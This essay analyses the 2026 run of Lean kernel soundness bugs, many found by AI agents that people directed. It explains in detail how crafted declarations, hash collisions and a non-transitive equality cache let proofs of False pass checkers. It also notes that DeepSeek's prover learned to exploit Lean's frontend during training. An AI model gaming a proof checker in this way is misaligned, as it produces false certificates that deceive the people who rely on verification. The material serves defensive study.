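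Only #14807 got an up-to-date version of nanoda to accept an invalid proof. It involves Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. The statement "some number is greater than 2" can be proved using 3 or 5 as the example, and Lean treats the two proofs as the same object. If a program could read the example out of a proof, it would get 3 from one and 5 from the other, and 3 = 5 would be provable in Lean.

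The kernel prevents this by not allowing data to be extracted from a proof. To apply the restriction, it simplifies the type and checks whether the result is a proposition. For some specially built inputs, the simplification got stuck, and the kernel classified the type as "not a proposition" and allowed the extraction when it should have rejected the input. The developers corrected the function responsible, then had to correct a second copy of the same code elsewhere in the kernel. That copy was already marked with a comment to use the shared function instead.

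The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that Selsam's last three bugs all need deliberately constructed input. The other five, which need a metaprogram, do too. So the search found several ways to deceive a person who checks somebody else's Lean code, but nothing that threatens a person who only compiles their own ordinary code.

Another flaw was outside the kernel, in Lean's string code. Trail of Bits used it in a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September after Lean's developers had fixed the code. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after receiving the report, and corrected the remaining mismatch between the code and its logical definition within five days.

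### When the order of the questions matters

Bug #14806 shows why years of ordinary proofs can leave a serious error untouched. Each piece of the code involved was reasonable by itself.

The kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions are the same after expanding definitions and carrying out calculations. For example, a proof of a fact about 2 + 2 should also count as a proof of that fact about 4. The function that checks this is called `is_def_eq`, short for "is definitionally equal". It is sound, which means that whenever it returns "equal", the two expressions are equal under Lean's rules. But it is incomplete, because it sometimes returns "not equal" for expressions that are equal.

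An incomplete test need not be transitive. It can find that v0 equals v1 and that v1 equals v2, yet fail to find that v0 equals v2. This can happen in Lean with recursive functions that carry a proof that they will eventually stop. The kernel can run such a function for one step only if the proof is written out in an explicit form. Consider three expressions:

- v0 is a call to the function in which the proof is just a named assumption.
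- v1 is the same call with the proof in explicit form.
- v2 is what v1 becomes after one step.

The kernel finds v0 equal to v1 because any two proofs of the same statement are interchangeable. It finds v1 equal to v2 by running the step. But when it compares v0 directly with v2, it can't run v0 because the named assumption contains nothing to evaluate, so it returns "not equal".

By itself, this is only a completeness bug, but it caused trouble because of how the kernel cached equality tests. These tests can be slow, so the kernel stored the successful results in a union-find, a structure that sorts items into groups. When a test found two expressions equal, the kernel merged their groups. If two expressions were already in the same group, the kernel returned "equal" without testing them. It takes 99 successful tests to put 100 equal expressions in one group, which then covers all 4,950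 possible comparisons between them.

Grouping assumes that equality is transitive. True equality is, but the kernel's test was not, so the result of a comparison could change:

```
compare v0 with v2  ->  not equal
compare v0 with v1  ->  equal      group: {v0, v1}
compare v1 with v2  ->  equal      group: {v0, v1, v2}
compare v0 with v2  ->  equal      (same group, so no test)
```

The last result is the correct one. The first two successes were sound, so v0 and v2 are equal, and the cache had filled a gap in the test. No single line implies anything false. The danger was that other parts of the kernel made the same comparison twice and relied on getting the same result.

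One such part generates the elimination rule for a new inductive type, which Lean calls a recursor. For the natural numbers, the user supplies a result for zero and a step function. The step function takes a number n and the result for n, and returns the result for n + 1. A recursor has a type, which sets out what the user must supply, and a computation rule, which determines what the recursor returns:

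```
result (n + 1)  =  step n (result n)
```

The type and the rule must agree on which arguments the step function takes, but OpenAI's crafted input made them disagree. In an example of this kind of mismatch from Lean's notes, the type requires the step function to take the earlier result, but the rule leaves it out. The rule then returns `step n`, a function that still needs its second argument, where the type specifies a finished result. If that result should be a number, the kernel treats a function as a number. An OpenAI agent used the flaw to produce two different proofs of False.

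An ordinary proof would reach this point only through several coincidences. It would have to contain three expressions for which the direct comparison fails but both links succeed. The kernel would have to compare v0 with v2 both before and after making the links, and both comparisons would have to affect the same recursor. Most people define types in a way that leaves nothing to compare. In a definition of binary trees, for example, the branches have type `Tree`, which the kernel recognizes by name.

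Even if an honest user encountered the order-dependent behaviour, it would probably look harmless. A correct proof might pass in one file and fail in another, depending on what the kernel had compared earlier, and the user would just rewrite the failing proof. Donaldson's work on hardware checkers showed how to turn a completeness bug into a false certificate, and #14806 is a more elaborate example.

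The developers replaced the union-find with a plain cache that stores only the pairs the kernel has compared. They also added a check on each recursor, since the kernel had been installing its own generated rules without rechecking them. The check must confirm that each rule's result has the type the recursor specifies, not just some type, because even the unfinished function `step n` has a type.

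The equality test itself remained non-transitive after these changes. On 3 December, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, wrote that the test seemed to be transitive in Lean's latest development build, adding "I think!" If so, the developers have removed the root cause as well.

### How much faster is this than before?

Eight soundness bugs in a month is far above any earlier rate. Lean 3 never had a reported soundness bug, and Coq's list grew by fewer than three entries a year. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few such bugs for many years before a "short spike" in 2026, which also affected other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

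The table counts three bugs that work only inside the kernel's own process and one in the runtime. Leaving those out gives four, though Coq's list is just as mixed. Even four bugs in a month is as many as Coq's old rate would produce in well over a year.

A single month also exaggerates the change, because people report bugs in bursts when they go looking for them. Lean had at least nine soundness bugs between January and early December 2026, including one that a user reported in January. That is three to four times Coq's average. Solver bugs increased by a similar factor, about fivefold, after OpFuzz, although Lean's own earlier rate was lower than Coq's.

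If people had hardly examined these kernels before, a harder search should have found bugs in code that users had relied on for years, and it did. Two of the eight bugs were in code that Lean 4's developers had added to the kernel to handle nested inductive types. Breitner thinks that concerns about the theory behind nested types were "blown out of proportion", but he agrees that the code for them involves awkward bookkeeping, which makes mistakes more likely. The bug in the module system, by contrast, was in a fairly recent part of Lean. These results provide little evidence about HOL Light and other very small kernels, which lack most of the features that failed here.

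### Better models or more attention?

People could find kernel bugs without an organized AI hunt. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted on 4 January 2026, presented a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that got past SafeVerify, a tool for checking submitted Lean proofs. The post doesn't mention using AI to find the bug.

Hanson's trick was to disguise the negative number −4,294,967,296 as a natural number and send it to the kernel in a metaprogram. The kernel then accepted two statements about this number, here called b:

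1. b is not less than or equal to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807.
2. 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 is not less than b.

For genuine natural numbers, one of the two comparisons has to hold, so denying both is a contradiction, from which Fermat's Last Theorem follows. The code is about twenty lines long, and the two lemmas are called `truly_marvelous_0` and `truly_marvelous_1`. Carneiro had also found a kernel bug in May 2025, so the low count in earlier years is at least partly due to how few people were trying.

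Attention also shaped the August results. Selsam's search came after the Collatz disproof had attracted wide notice, and it accounts for six of the eight bugs in the table. Without it, the "spike" would have been two bugs. Selsam had also worked on Lean, so expert knowledge is as hard to separate from the models' ability here as in Stérin's experiment.

But attention alone doesn't explain the timing in July, since nobody had announced a hunt. Around 21 July, about a week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug that Kumar's disproof later exploited. Lean released the fix for Hulin's bug on 22 July, and Kumar published on 25 July. According to de Moura, Breitner attributes the coincidence between Chen's report and Kumar's disproof to the recent availability of models strong enough to find the Lean bug. Hulin's discovery in the same week fits that explanation, though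 three events are a small sample.

The difference between March and August is better evidence. In March, Stérin's agents looked for a proof of False with expert help but didn't find one in the official kernel. A few months later, OpenAI's models found six of the eight bugs. Suppose that all eight were already there in March, and that Stérin's agents had the same independent chance of finding each. If that chance had been above 31%, they would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. So a well-directed search with a strong model in March probably had a fairly low chance of finding any particular one of these bugs.

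This still isn't a clean comparison of models. Stérin's agents divided about 72 hours among several checkers, while OpenAI may have spent far more computing time on Lean alone. OpenAI also used a model specialized in cybersecurity and other models that it hadn't released. Some of the bugs may have been introduced after March, most plausibly the one in the module system.

The timing of the search was probably due to attention, and the number of bugs it found to better models. Without the models, more attention would probably have led the few people who know the kernel well to make further discoveries like Hanson's, one at a time. With them, one person at OpenAI could report six soundness bugs in about three weeks.

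Humans directed the agents in all of these cases. In December, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without an explicit request, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. His observation is consistent with the public record on kernel bugs, although DeepSeek's small prover did learn to exploit Lean's frontend during training.

Researchers could measure the effect of better models fairly directly, because Lean's old versions are still available. They could give the March version of the kernel to Claude Opus 4.6 and to a current model, with the same tips, tools and computing budget. The current model would need to work without the later release notes, since those describe all eight bugs.

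## How is a programming error turned into a proof of False?

A missing check lets the kernel accept input it should reject. To turn this into a proof of False, an attacker must work out what the kernel will do with the bad input and use that behavior to derive a contradiction. For decades, security researchers have studied this exploitation stage in ordinary software, where the goal is usually to take control of a computer.

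### Borrowed instructions

The classic case is the buffer overflow, in which a program copies text into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. If the text is too long, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That may include the return address, where the processor continues when the current function ends, so whoever sent the text can choose what the computer runs next.

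At first, attackers put their own machine code in the text and pointed the return address at it. In 1997 the hacker Solar Designer pointed it at useful code already in the target program. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes how others then chained several pieces of the target's code together, until attackers could build almost any program this way while supplying only data.

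Bratus and colleagues call each borrowed piece a "weird instruction" and the computer built from these pieces a "weird machine". Dullien (2011) credits Bratus with the term. One of their examples comes from a well-known memory manager, which kept its free blocks in a list and stored the list's links right beside the blocks. An attacker who overflowed one block could overwrite the links of the next. When the program later freed that block, the memory manager updated its list as designed, but it used the attacker's unexpected data and so wrote four bytes of the attacker's choice to an address of the attacker's choice.

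Bratus and colleagues describe three steps in building an exploit. The attacker finds places where input can change the target's internal state, reduces these to a few reliable operations, and combines the operations into a program. Super Mario World players did much the same when they used turtle shells to write instructions for the console. Bratus and colleagues compare a working exploit to a mathematical proof, because running it proves that the target can perform a computation that people thought it could not.

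### One flipped bit

Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, gives exact definitions. A programmer has an intended machine in mind, with certain states and certain steps between them. The finished program imitates that machine on a real computer, whose memory can hold many combinations of values that the programmer never planned for. Dullien sorts the computer's states into three groups:

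- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step and always leads to a sane state.
- A weird state is any other state.

A program that reaches a weird state can keep performing the operations written for sane states, with each new input selecting another operation. The inputs then act as a program for the weird machine. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable sane state to start from, entering a weird state, and then programming the weird machine until it violates a security property.

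Dullien's example is a small server that stores pairs of passwords and secrets. Anyone who sends a stored password gets the matching secret, and the server then deletes the pair. An attacker should have no better way to get somebody else's secret than guessing a 32-bit password. He then lets the attacker flip a single bit of the server's memory.

One version of the server keeps its records in a linked list. Each record fills three memory cells with a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attacker first stores and removes pairs until memory looks like this, where the last record is the victim's:

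```
cell      3  4  5  |  6  7  8  |  9  10 11
content   p3 s3 n3 |  p4 s4 n4 |  pd sd nd
```

The link n3 contains 6, the address of the next record. Flipping its last bit changes it to 7, so the server now reads cells 7, 8 and 9 as a record, with s4 as the password and n4 as the secret. The attacker chose s4, so they can send it as a password. The server replies with n4, which is useless, and then frees the three cells. To free them, it writes the address of the next free space, 12, into the third cell, which held the victim's password. The attacker sends 12 as the password and receives the victim's secret.

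Every operation after the bit flip was part of the server's normal work. The other version of the server stores its records in a plain array, without links, and searches up to 5,000 entries. Dullien proves that the same bit flip gives an attacker almost no advantage there. An attacker who can't flip bits could achieve as much with at most 10,000 extra messages, which is few compared with the 4.3 billion possible passwords.

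Only the faster design was exploitable. Lean's developers made a similar trade when they replaced the kernel's union-find, which had allowed two proofs of False, with a plain cache that stores less.

### The proof as a program

In a proof assistant, the intended machine is a list of declarations that follow the rules of the logic, and each step adds one more. If the logic is consistent, no sequence of these steps proves False without axioms. A weird state is a list that contains a declaration the kernel should have rejected.

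A proof that exploits a kernel bug is much like a program that exploits a bug in its interpreter, because Lean proof terms are programs that the kernel evaluates as it checks them. When a new proof uses an old declaration, the kernel relies on the declaration's stated type without rechecking it, so an error in one declaration can affect everything built on it.

This is another reason honest users don't find soundness bugs. A user who entered a weird state by accident would still be unlikely to get a proof of False, because reaching a contradiction takes further steps that make sense only to someone looking for one. The bad declaration would probably sit in a file while the user went on proving true theorems.

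It is also hard to judge whether a bug is exploitable. Dullien compares a new vulnerability to the instruction set of a computer that nobody has programmed. He lists flaws in the Sendmail mail program, flaws in the Apache web server and random bit flips in hardware as problems that much of the field thought harmless until somebody exploited them. The "probably non exploitable" group on Coq's bug list is therefore little reassurance. AI agents are well suited to programming such an unfamiliar machine by trial and error, because they can read the kernel's source, run an attempt and revise it.

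*The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) applied the idea to formal proof twelve years before the Lean attacks. With proof-carrying code, a computer runs an untrusted program only if the program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for powerful AI is a version of this. Vanegue reviewed attacks on four parts of such systems: the policy, the memory model, the machine model and the formal system itself. A program that comes with a proof can still perform a hidden "shadow execution" if the proof doesn't rule it out.

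Most of those attacks don't need a faulty checker. If the model of the machine leaves something out, a correct proof about the model doesn't cover everything the real computer does. Lean's string bug was similar, since the function's logical definition and its compiled code gave different answers. With a kernel soundness bug, by contrast, the weird machine is in the checker, and the proof itself is invalid.

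### Inside the Collatz disproof

Bug #14576 concerned nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. Here is a harmless example:

```
structure Labelled (A : Type) (b : Bool) where
  item : A

inductive E where
  | leaf : E
  | mk   : Labelled E true → E
```

`Labelled` has two parameters, but its only field, `item`, uses just the first, so the second, `b`, is a phantom parameter. The constructor `E.mk` applies `Labelled` to `E` and `true`.

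The kernel can't directly generate reasoning rules for a type like E. It first makes a simpler working copy, in which a temporary type takes the place of `Labelled E true`:

```
E    has constructors   leaf : E   and   mk : Aux → E
Aux  has constructor    mk : E → Aux
```

The value `true` has disappeared because no field of `Labelled` needed it. De Moura explains that the kernel checked the working copy, so it never checked the types of arguments in phantom positions. An attacker could replace `true` with a meaningless expression, and the kernel would accept the definition of E with that expression still in it.

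Kumar's disproof used a bad projection. A projection takes a numbered field out of a value and names the structure that value should belong to. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a regression test based on the disproof, gives the expression as `C.0 (C.0 w)`. This expression means "take the first field of w, then take the first field of the result", and it treats the value as a C both times, but w belongs to an unrelated structure, W. If a checker confuses two structures, it could take the value from one and its type from the other. It might then treat a truth value as a proof.

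Lean's kernel would have accepted any ill-typed expression in that position, so Kumar could have used something simpler than a projection that named the wrong structure. The choice makes sense because this was one of the few bad expressions that would also get past nanoda, which checked arguments in phantom positions but failed to verify the structure's name in a projection. In its Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July, the Lean team warns that other bugs in external checkers could serve the same purpose.

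The table compares the attack with Dullien's password server.

| Stage | Password server | Collatz disproof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a starting state | Arrange records next to the victim's | Define a type with a phantom parameter and two unrelated structures |
| Enter a weird state | Flip one bit in a link | Register a type with a bad projection in the phantom position |
| Program the weird machine | Send two passwords | Apply the kernel's ordinary rules to the new type |
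| Violate the security property | Receive the secret without knowing the password | Prove False without any axioms |

The attack also worked on lean4lean, whose code for inductive types followed the official kernel's. De Moura thinks Mario Carneiro would have found the bug when proving that part of lean4lean correct, because the missing check would have blocked the proof.

### Was a hash collision to blame?

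Two accounts of the bug give different causes. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, sent to a security mailing list on 2 August, Brossard (2026) wrote under the heading "Root Cause" that the kernel failed to check the names in projections, and that a "carefully engineered collision" between hashes let an attacker get around a rule about types. De Moura's postmortem, dated 1 August, attributes the bug to the unchecked phantom arguments and doesn't mention hashes.

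A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a longer piece of data. Comparing two hashes is quicker than comparing two large expressions. If the hashes differ, the expressions differ, but equal hashes don't prove that the expressions are the same, because many expressions share each hash. VulnCheck's later advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, explains that the exploit padded two expressions until their hashes matched, which defeated the kernel's caching. It calls this "the technique used to reach the flaw, not its cause".

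Lean's regression test supports De Moura and VulnCheck's view that the hash collision was not the underlying flaw. The test file still contains the collision, but the corrected kernel rejects the file because the kernel now checks the phantom argument. If the collision had been the underlying flaw, this check should not have been enough to stop the attack. Fifteen of the 19 checkers and versions on the test's page reject the file. The two that accept it are an old official kernel and an entry called "parse-only".

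Brossard was probably describing the exploit rather than the bug. The published proof contained both the bad projection and the collision, and the projection was included to exploit nanoda's error. He also wrote that no stable release contained the fix, although Lean had issued version 4.32.2 five days earlier. His practical test was still valid. His separate demonstration proved 0 = 1 on version 4.31.0 with the strictest kernel setting, and Lean's own rechecking tool accepted the result.

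The collision is a good example of a weird instruction. Two particular expressions have a one in 4.3 billion chance of sharing a 32-bit hash by accident. But if an attacker makes 65,536 versions of each by adding harmless padding, there are 4.3 billion pairs, and on average one of them will have matching hashes. A computer can calculate the 131,072 hashes almost instantly.

Attackers can also reuse the method of arranging matching hashes. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* covers the later bug in which equality tests depended on their order. The faulty kernels used their stored groups as a shortcut only when two expressions had equal hashes, so that attack needed matching hashes too. Hash collisions are normal, and they helped attackers only when combined with an error elsewhere.

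### What was the model asked to do?

De Moura writes that Kumar produced the disproof "with AI assistance". The postmortem, Lean's release notes and Brossard's advisory don't record the prompt or which parts of the work the model did. The release notes credit Kumar with discovering the bug and Kiran Gopinathan with reporting it, while Brossard credits Gopinathan with both. The release notes' account is more plausible, because Kumar's proof exploited the bug three days before Gopinathan reported it.

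Indirect evidence suggests that Kumar made the exploit deliberately. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the post that announced the $256 wager, he found the bug and used it "cheekily" to launch his company. The company uses Candle, which Kumar helped write. Candle is a version of the prover HOL Light with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, so a false theorem that passed two Lean checkers was good publicity for it. The Lean proof also contains padded expressions with matching hashes, which an honest attempt at the Collatz conjecture would not need.

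A model could conceivably have come up with the exploit while trying to solve the Collatz conjecture honestly, and Kumar could then have recognized what it had done, but nothing in the public accounts supports this. The case is therefore evidence that a person and a model could together build a working exploit for two kernels in July 2026. It doesn't show how often a model would do so without being asked.

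### From memory corruption to a false theorem

The Collatz disproof corrupted the kernel's list of declarations but left the computer's memory intact. Bug #14838, in which Lean's count of the references to an object overflowed, was closer to the attacks that Bratus and colleagues describe. After the runtime had freed the object too early, it could reuse that memory for something else. The kernel would then follow an old reference and read the new contents as the original object, an error called a use-after-free.

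The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.34.0 don't explain how an attacker could get from there to a proof of False. One possible way is to replace an expression after the kernel has checked it and before the kernel stores it. Adams did something similar in HOL Light when he changed the name of a constant without going through the kernel.

The attack would have worked even if the kernel's type-checking code had been perfect. Bratus and colleagues argue that a system's trustworthiness depends on all its layers together, so a secure server that relies on buggy libraries is "hardly trustworthy". A proof that Lean's rules are consistent does not show that a counter in the runtime works correctly. A correctness proof for a kernel written in Lean would not have ruled out this bug either if it was based on the assumption that the runtime worked.

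Lean's developers fixed the bug with a method from Koka, another programming language. When a counter overflows, the runtime now freezes the object and never frees it. The program may waste a little memory, but no reference can point to something else as a result. No attacker can now reach the weird state, whereas the old requirement for 18 GB of free memory only made it harder to reach.

### Check first, process later

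Sassaman, Bratus and Patterson (2011) argue that weird machines appear when a program fails to recognize bad input. Code deep inside the program then receives input it wasn't written to handle, and an attacker can use the resulting behavior as instructions. The remedy, called language-theoretic security (LangSec), is to treat a program's inputs as a language. The designers define exactly which inputs are valid and keep the definition simple. A recognizer checks each input completely and passes only valid ones to the rest of the program.

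LangSec conflicts with Postel's principle, the long-standing advice that internet software should be liberal in what it accepts from others. Bratus and colleagues want designers to rethink this principle. Two programs that accept the same malformed message may interpret it differently, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Philipp's AI-written proof checkers had a flaw of this kind, in which two parsers read the same name differently.

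The bug in #14576 arose because the kernel transformed its input before fully checking it, and the transformation removed the part that was wrong. The fix checks the nested types, including their phantom arguments, instead of relying on the working copy alone.

A second change, #14582, goes further by narrowing the input language. Inside its own definition, an inductive type may now appear only with its own parameters. The definition of `List A`, for example, can mention `List A` but not `List Nat`. Lean's frontend already enforced this rule, but the kernel could miss violations in the phantom position or in an expression that disappears when the kernel simplifies it, such as an argument to a function that ignores it.

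This restriction doesn't affect honest users, because the frontend would have rejected the excluded definitions anyway. It leaves fewer options for attackers who send declarations straight to the kernel. It also brings the inputs the kernel accepts closer to those people write, so years of ordinary use become somewhat better evidence of the kernel's soundness.

Two other changes from the same summer fit the LangSec approach. When the kernel can't determine whether something is a proposition, it now rejects the input, where it previously treated that thing as a non-proposition. It also now limits the size of whole numbers. Without a limit, an attacker could use the eight characters `2^(2^40)` to write a number that fills 137 GB.

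The new check on recursors is different because it examines rules that the kernel itself generated. Dullien recommends defences of this type, which detect large classes of weird states and stop the program quickly. He is sceptical of defences that block one particular exploit, because a single bug probably has an unlimited number of them.

The equality-test bug supports his point. One proof of False used it to create a recursor whose type and computation rule did not match, which the recursor check would block. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* covers another proof built on the same bug. In that proof, the kernel was inconsistent about whether a certain structure was a proposition. It treated the structure's values as interchangeable proofs for one purpose and as data for another. An attacker could read a truth value from that data, so "true" would equal "false". Checking recursors alone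 may not have stopped this second proof, so the developers also had to remove the order-dependence that both proofs relied on.

### Why the input can't be made simple

LangSec works best for inputs such as network messages, which a program can validate before acting on them. A kernel can't fully separate the two steps, because checking its input means running part of it. If a theorem is about lists of length 4 and somebody applies it to a list of length 2 + 2, the kernel has to calculate 2 + 2 to find out whether the input is valid. In other proofs, the calculation may involve a long recursive function that the user wrote.

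Bratus and colleagues explain that an algorithm can decide whether two parsers accept the same inputs if the language is simple, but that beyond a certain level of complexity, no algorithm can do so in every case. Lean's proof language is well beyond that level, since some inputs make its type checker run forever. No general procedure can therefore confirm that Lean's kernel and nanoda agree on every possible proof. People can still prove that a particular kernel is correct, but they or an AI must find the proof.

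Lean's limit on the size of whole numbers is a compromise. Users can raise it because some legitimate proofs need very large numbers. Any fixed limit will exclude some legitimate work or leave room for some attacks.

The input language can be simplified by taking features out of the kernel, as the HOL provers do. According to Paulson, they construct an inductive type as the smallest set closed under its constructors, justify a recursive function by proving that it terminates, and do arithmetic by manipulating binary digits inside the logic. Paulson admits that this work is "like breaking rocks", but the kernel has to check only elementary steps.

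A simple logic doesn't help if attackers can reach the kernel through something more powerful. HOL Light's rules are about as simple as any prover's, but its users write their proofs as OCaml programs, and Adams attacked it through OCaml. Lean has the same problem with metaprograms. Its export format avoids this because an exported file contains only declarations and their expressions, and the checker that reads it doesn't run any of the author's code.

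This blocked three of the summer's bugs, which could be exploited only from inside the kernel's process. The Collatz disproof still worked after export because it didn't need a metaprogram once the bad declaration existed. The exported file contained only data, and the kernel completed the disproof by evaluating it.

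## Do the bugs run out, and how much risk is left?

Lean's developers fixed all eight kernel soundness bugs that came to light in the summer of 2026. If developers changed the kernel only to fix bugs, and no fix introduced a new one, the bugs would eventually run out. But new finds usually become very rare well before then, so a tester who has found nothing for weeks has to judge whether no bugs remain or the search has found only the easy ones.

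### Why the discovery curve flattens

Suppose a kernel has ten soundness bugs. A random generator triggers the first once in 1,000 inputs on average, the second once in 10,000, and so on, down to once in a trillion for the tenth. The generator tries 100 million inputs a day.

| Time | Inputs tried | Bugs found (on average) | Bugs left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 10^8 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 days | 10^9 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
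| 100 days | 10^10 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 days | 10^11 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

A graph of bugs found against time rises steeply on the first day and then looks almost flat, although four bugs remain in the kernel. The chance that the next input triggers an unfound bug keeps falling, from about 5 in a billion after the first day to about 5 in a trillion after 1,000 days. That is reassuring for honest users if their proofs resemble the generator's inputs. The number of bugs left matters more to an attacker, who needs only one and may be able to find it by reading the source code.

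Real programs behave much like this. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They found that each additional bug in a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it, rather than adding a few. They simulated the extra machines by speeding up recordings of ordinary campaigns, as if many machines had shared every discovery instantly. Real machines share less well, so each new bug would require even more of them.

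Finding the same bugs again is easy by comparison. One machine took almost six hours to trigger crashes in 166 of the test campaigns, and by the same method 512 machines would have done it in under a minute.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines find nothing new for a month, so Google rents 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. A defender who searches first therefore gets a large advantage, but only over attackers who search in the same way.

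A flat curve can also start rising again. When Böhme and Falk fuzzed libxml2, a library for reading structured text, the fuzzer suddenly began reaching more new code. They let the campaigns run for three months and found two phases of growth. In the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. A tester looking at the flat part of either curve could not have known whether it would rise again.

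### Counting species

Ecologists surveying rainforest insects have a similar problem. They catch many individuals, see some species only once, and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing. Each input is an individual, and its species is the kind of behaviour it causes, such as the path it takes through the program and whether the program crashes.

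The central formula is the Good–Turing estimate. If a fuzzer has tried n inputs, and f1 species have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new species is about:

```
f1 / n
```

To see why, we can set aside one of the n inputs at random. Its species is missing from the rest only if it is one of the f1 species that appeared once, so the chance of picking such an input is f1/n. If the next input comes from the same source as the others, it should have about the same chance of showing a new species.

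A second formula, Chao1, also uses f2, the number of species seen exactly twice. It estimates the number of unseen species as roughly f1²/(2·f2), so many species seen once and few seen twice suggest that many remain unseen.

Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a week on a library that reads JPEG images. The table shows the first day.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
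| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 78% | 98% |

Between 12 and 24 hours into the run, AFL's chance of finding a new path fell ninefold. Testers who went by the time since the last discovery, as they often do, would have thought the search was speeding up. At 12 hours, AFL had last found a new path almost 18 minutes earlier, but at 24 hours it had found one just 31 seconds earlier.

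The estimates of the total were less accurate. After 12 hours, Chao1 implied that AFL could reach about 6,370 paths, and after 24 hours, about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and no crashes, and the estimated total was 5,408. The first estimate was about 18% above the number of paths AFL found that week, and the second was too low.

Böhme also predicted how much of the library's code AFL would cover later. Most of the predictions were within one percentage point of the actual coverage. The worst came ten minutes into the campaign, when the formula predicted 71.7% coverage after another five minutes but AFL reached 83.3%. AFL is a feedback-guided fuzzer, so a lucky input changes what it tries next, and the formulas assume that this doesn't happen. In tests on six programs, with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates still had fairly low bias and improved as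 the campaigns went on.

A new kind of crash counts as a new species, so the chance of finding a new kind of crash is at most the chance of finding a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies this to campaigns that have found no errors, where Good–Turing still gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one.

This works only for errors that the test can recognize. A crash in an image library is easy to detect, but a kernel can accept a badly typed term without any visible failure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. An accepted proof of False is conclusive evidence of a soundness bug, but most inputs that trigger such a bug don't produce one, so a tester who counts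 only proofs of False will greatly undercount the kernel's errors.

### A campaign with no failures

If a test has run n times without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the bound.

Suppose a generator sends a kernel 10^8 random terms that should all be rejected, and the kernel rejects every one. The rate of false acceptance is then below 3 × 10^-8 with 95% confidence, which still allows for about 30 false acceptances in the next 10^9 proofs. At 2,500 terms a second, the speed estimated earlier for the con-leche kernel, one machine could run these tests in 11 hours. Two weeks of testing on the same machine would lower the limit to about one false acceptance in 10^9 proofs.

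The rule of three usually gives a tighter limit on the failure rate than Good–Turing. For the first day of the JPEG campaign, it gives 2.4 × 10^-8, about a thirtieth of the Good–Turing figure. Good–Turing is more useful for judging whether a fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour.

Neither limit reaches zero. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that testers can't report with any confidence that no vulnerability exists, however long a fuzzer runs without finding one. This is compatible with the rule of three, which shows only that failures are rare among inputs of the kind tried.

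The limit also holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, and inputs from a search process may not. For example, a generator that wrote ordinary Lean text could never have triggered the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. As more tests passed, the rule of three would have given an ever smaller limit on the failure rate, but that limit would not have applied to metaprograms.

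The fuzzing of BCF's checker and Keel, the Linux proof checkers described earlier, is a more realistic example. Keel did not crash on any of about 64 million altered proofs, so by the rule of three, fewer than one in 21 million proofs from that fuzzer would crash it. But the same fuzzing found only five of the 13 known bugs in BCF's checker. If that checker had contained only the other eight, the fuzzer would have found nothing, and the rule would have given an equally low crash rate despite the eight bugs.

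### Two hunts and their overlap

To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for estimating the number of bugs.

Say that one team finds 20 bugs in a kernel and another team finds 15 in the same version, with five in common. The second team found five of the first team's 20 bugs, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all the bugs, there are 60:

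```
20 × 15 / 5 = 60
```

The teams have found 30 different bugs between them, so about 30 remain. This estimate is rough because the teams found so few bugs in common. With an overlap of three, the estimated total would have been 100 bugs, and with an overlap of eight it would have been 38.

The formula assumes that a bug found by one team is no more or less likely than any other bug to be found by the second team. That is rarely true, because some bugs are easier to find than others, and teams with similar tools tend to find the same easy ones. For example, a kernel might have 20 easy bugs, each of which a team has a 70% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. Each team would find about 15 bugs, and about ten of those would be found by both. The formula would then give an estimate of about 22 bugs, when the kernel has 100. So if two hunts use the same language model,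 list of past bugs and expert tips, the estimate will mostly reflect how many bugs are easy for that model to find. The estimate can also be far too high if the teams agree to search different files, because they will then have almost no bugs in common.

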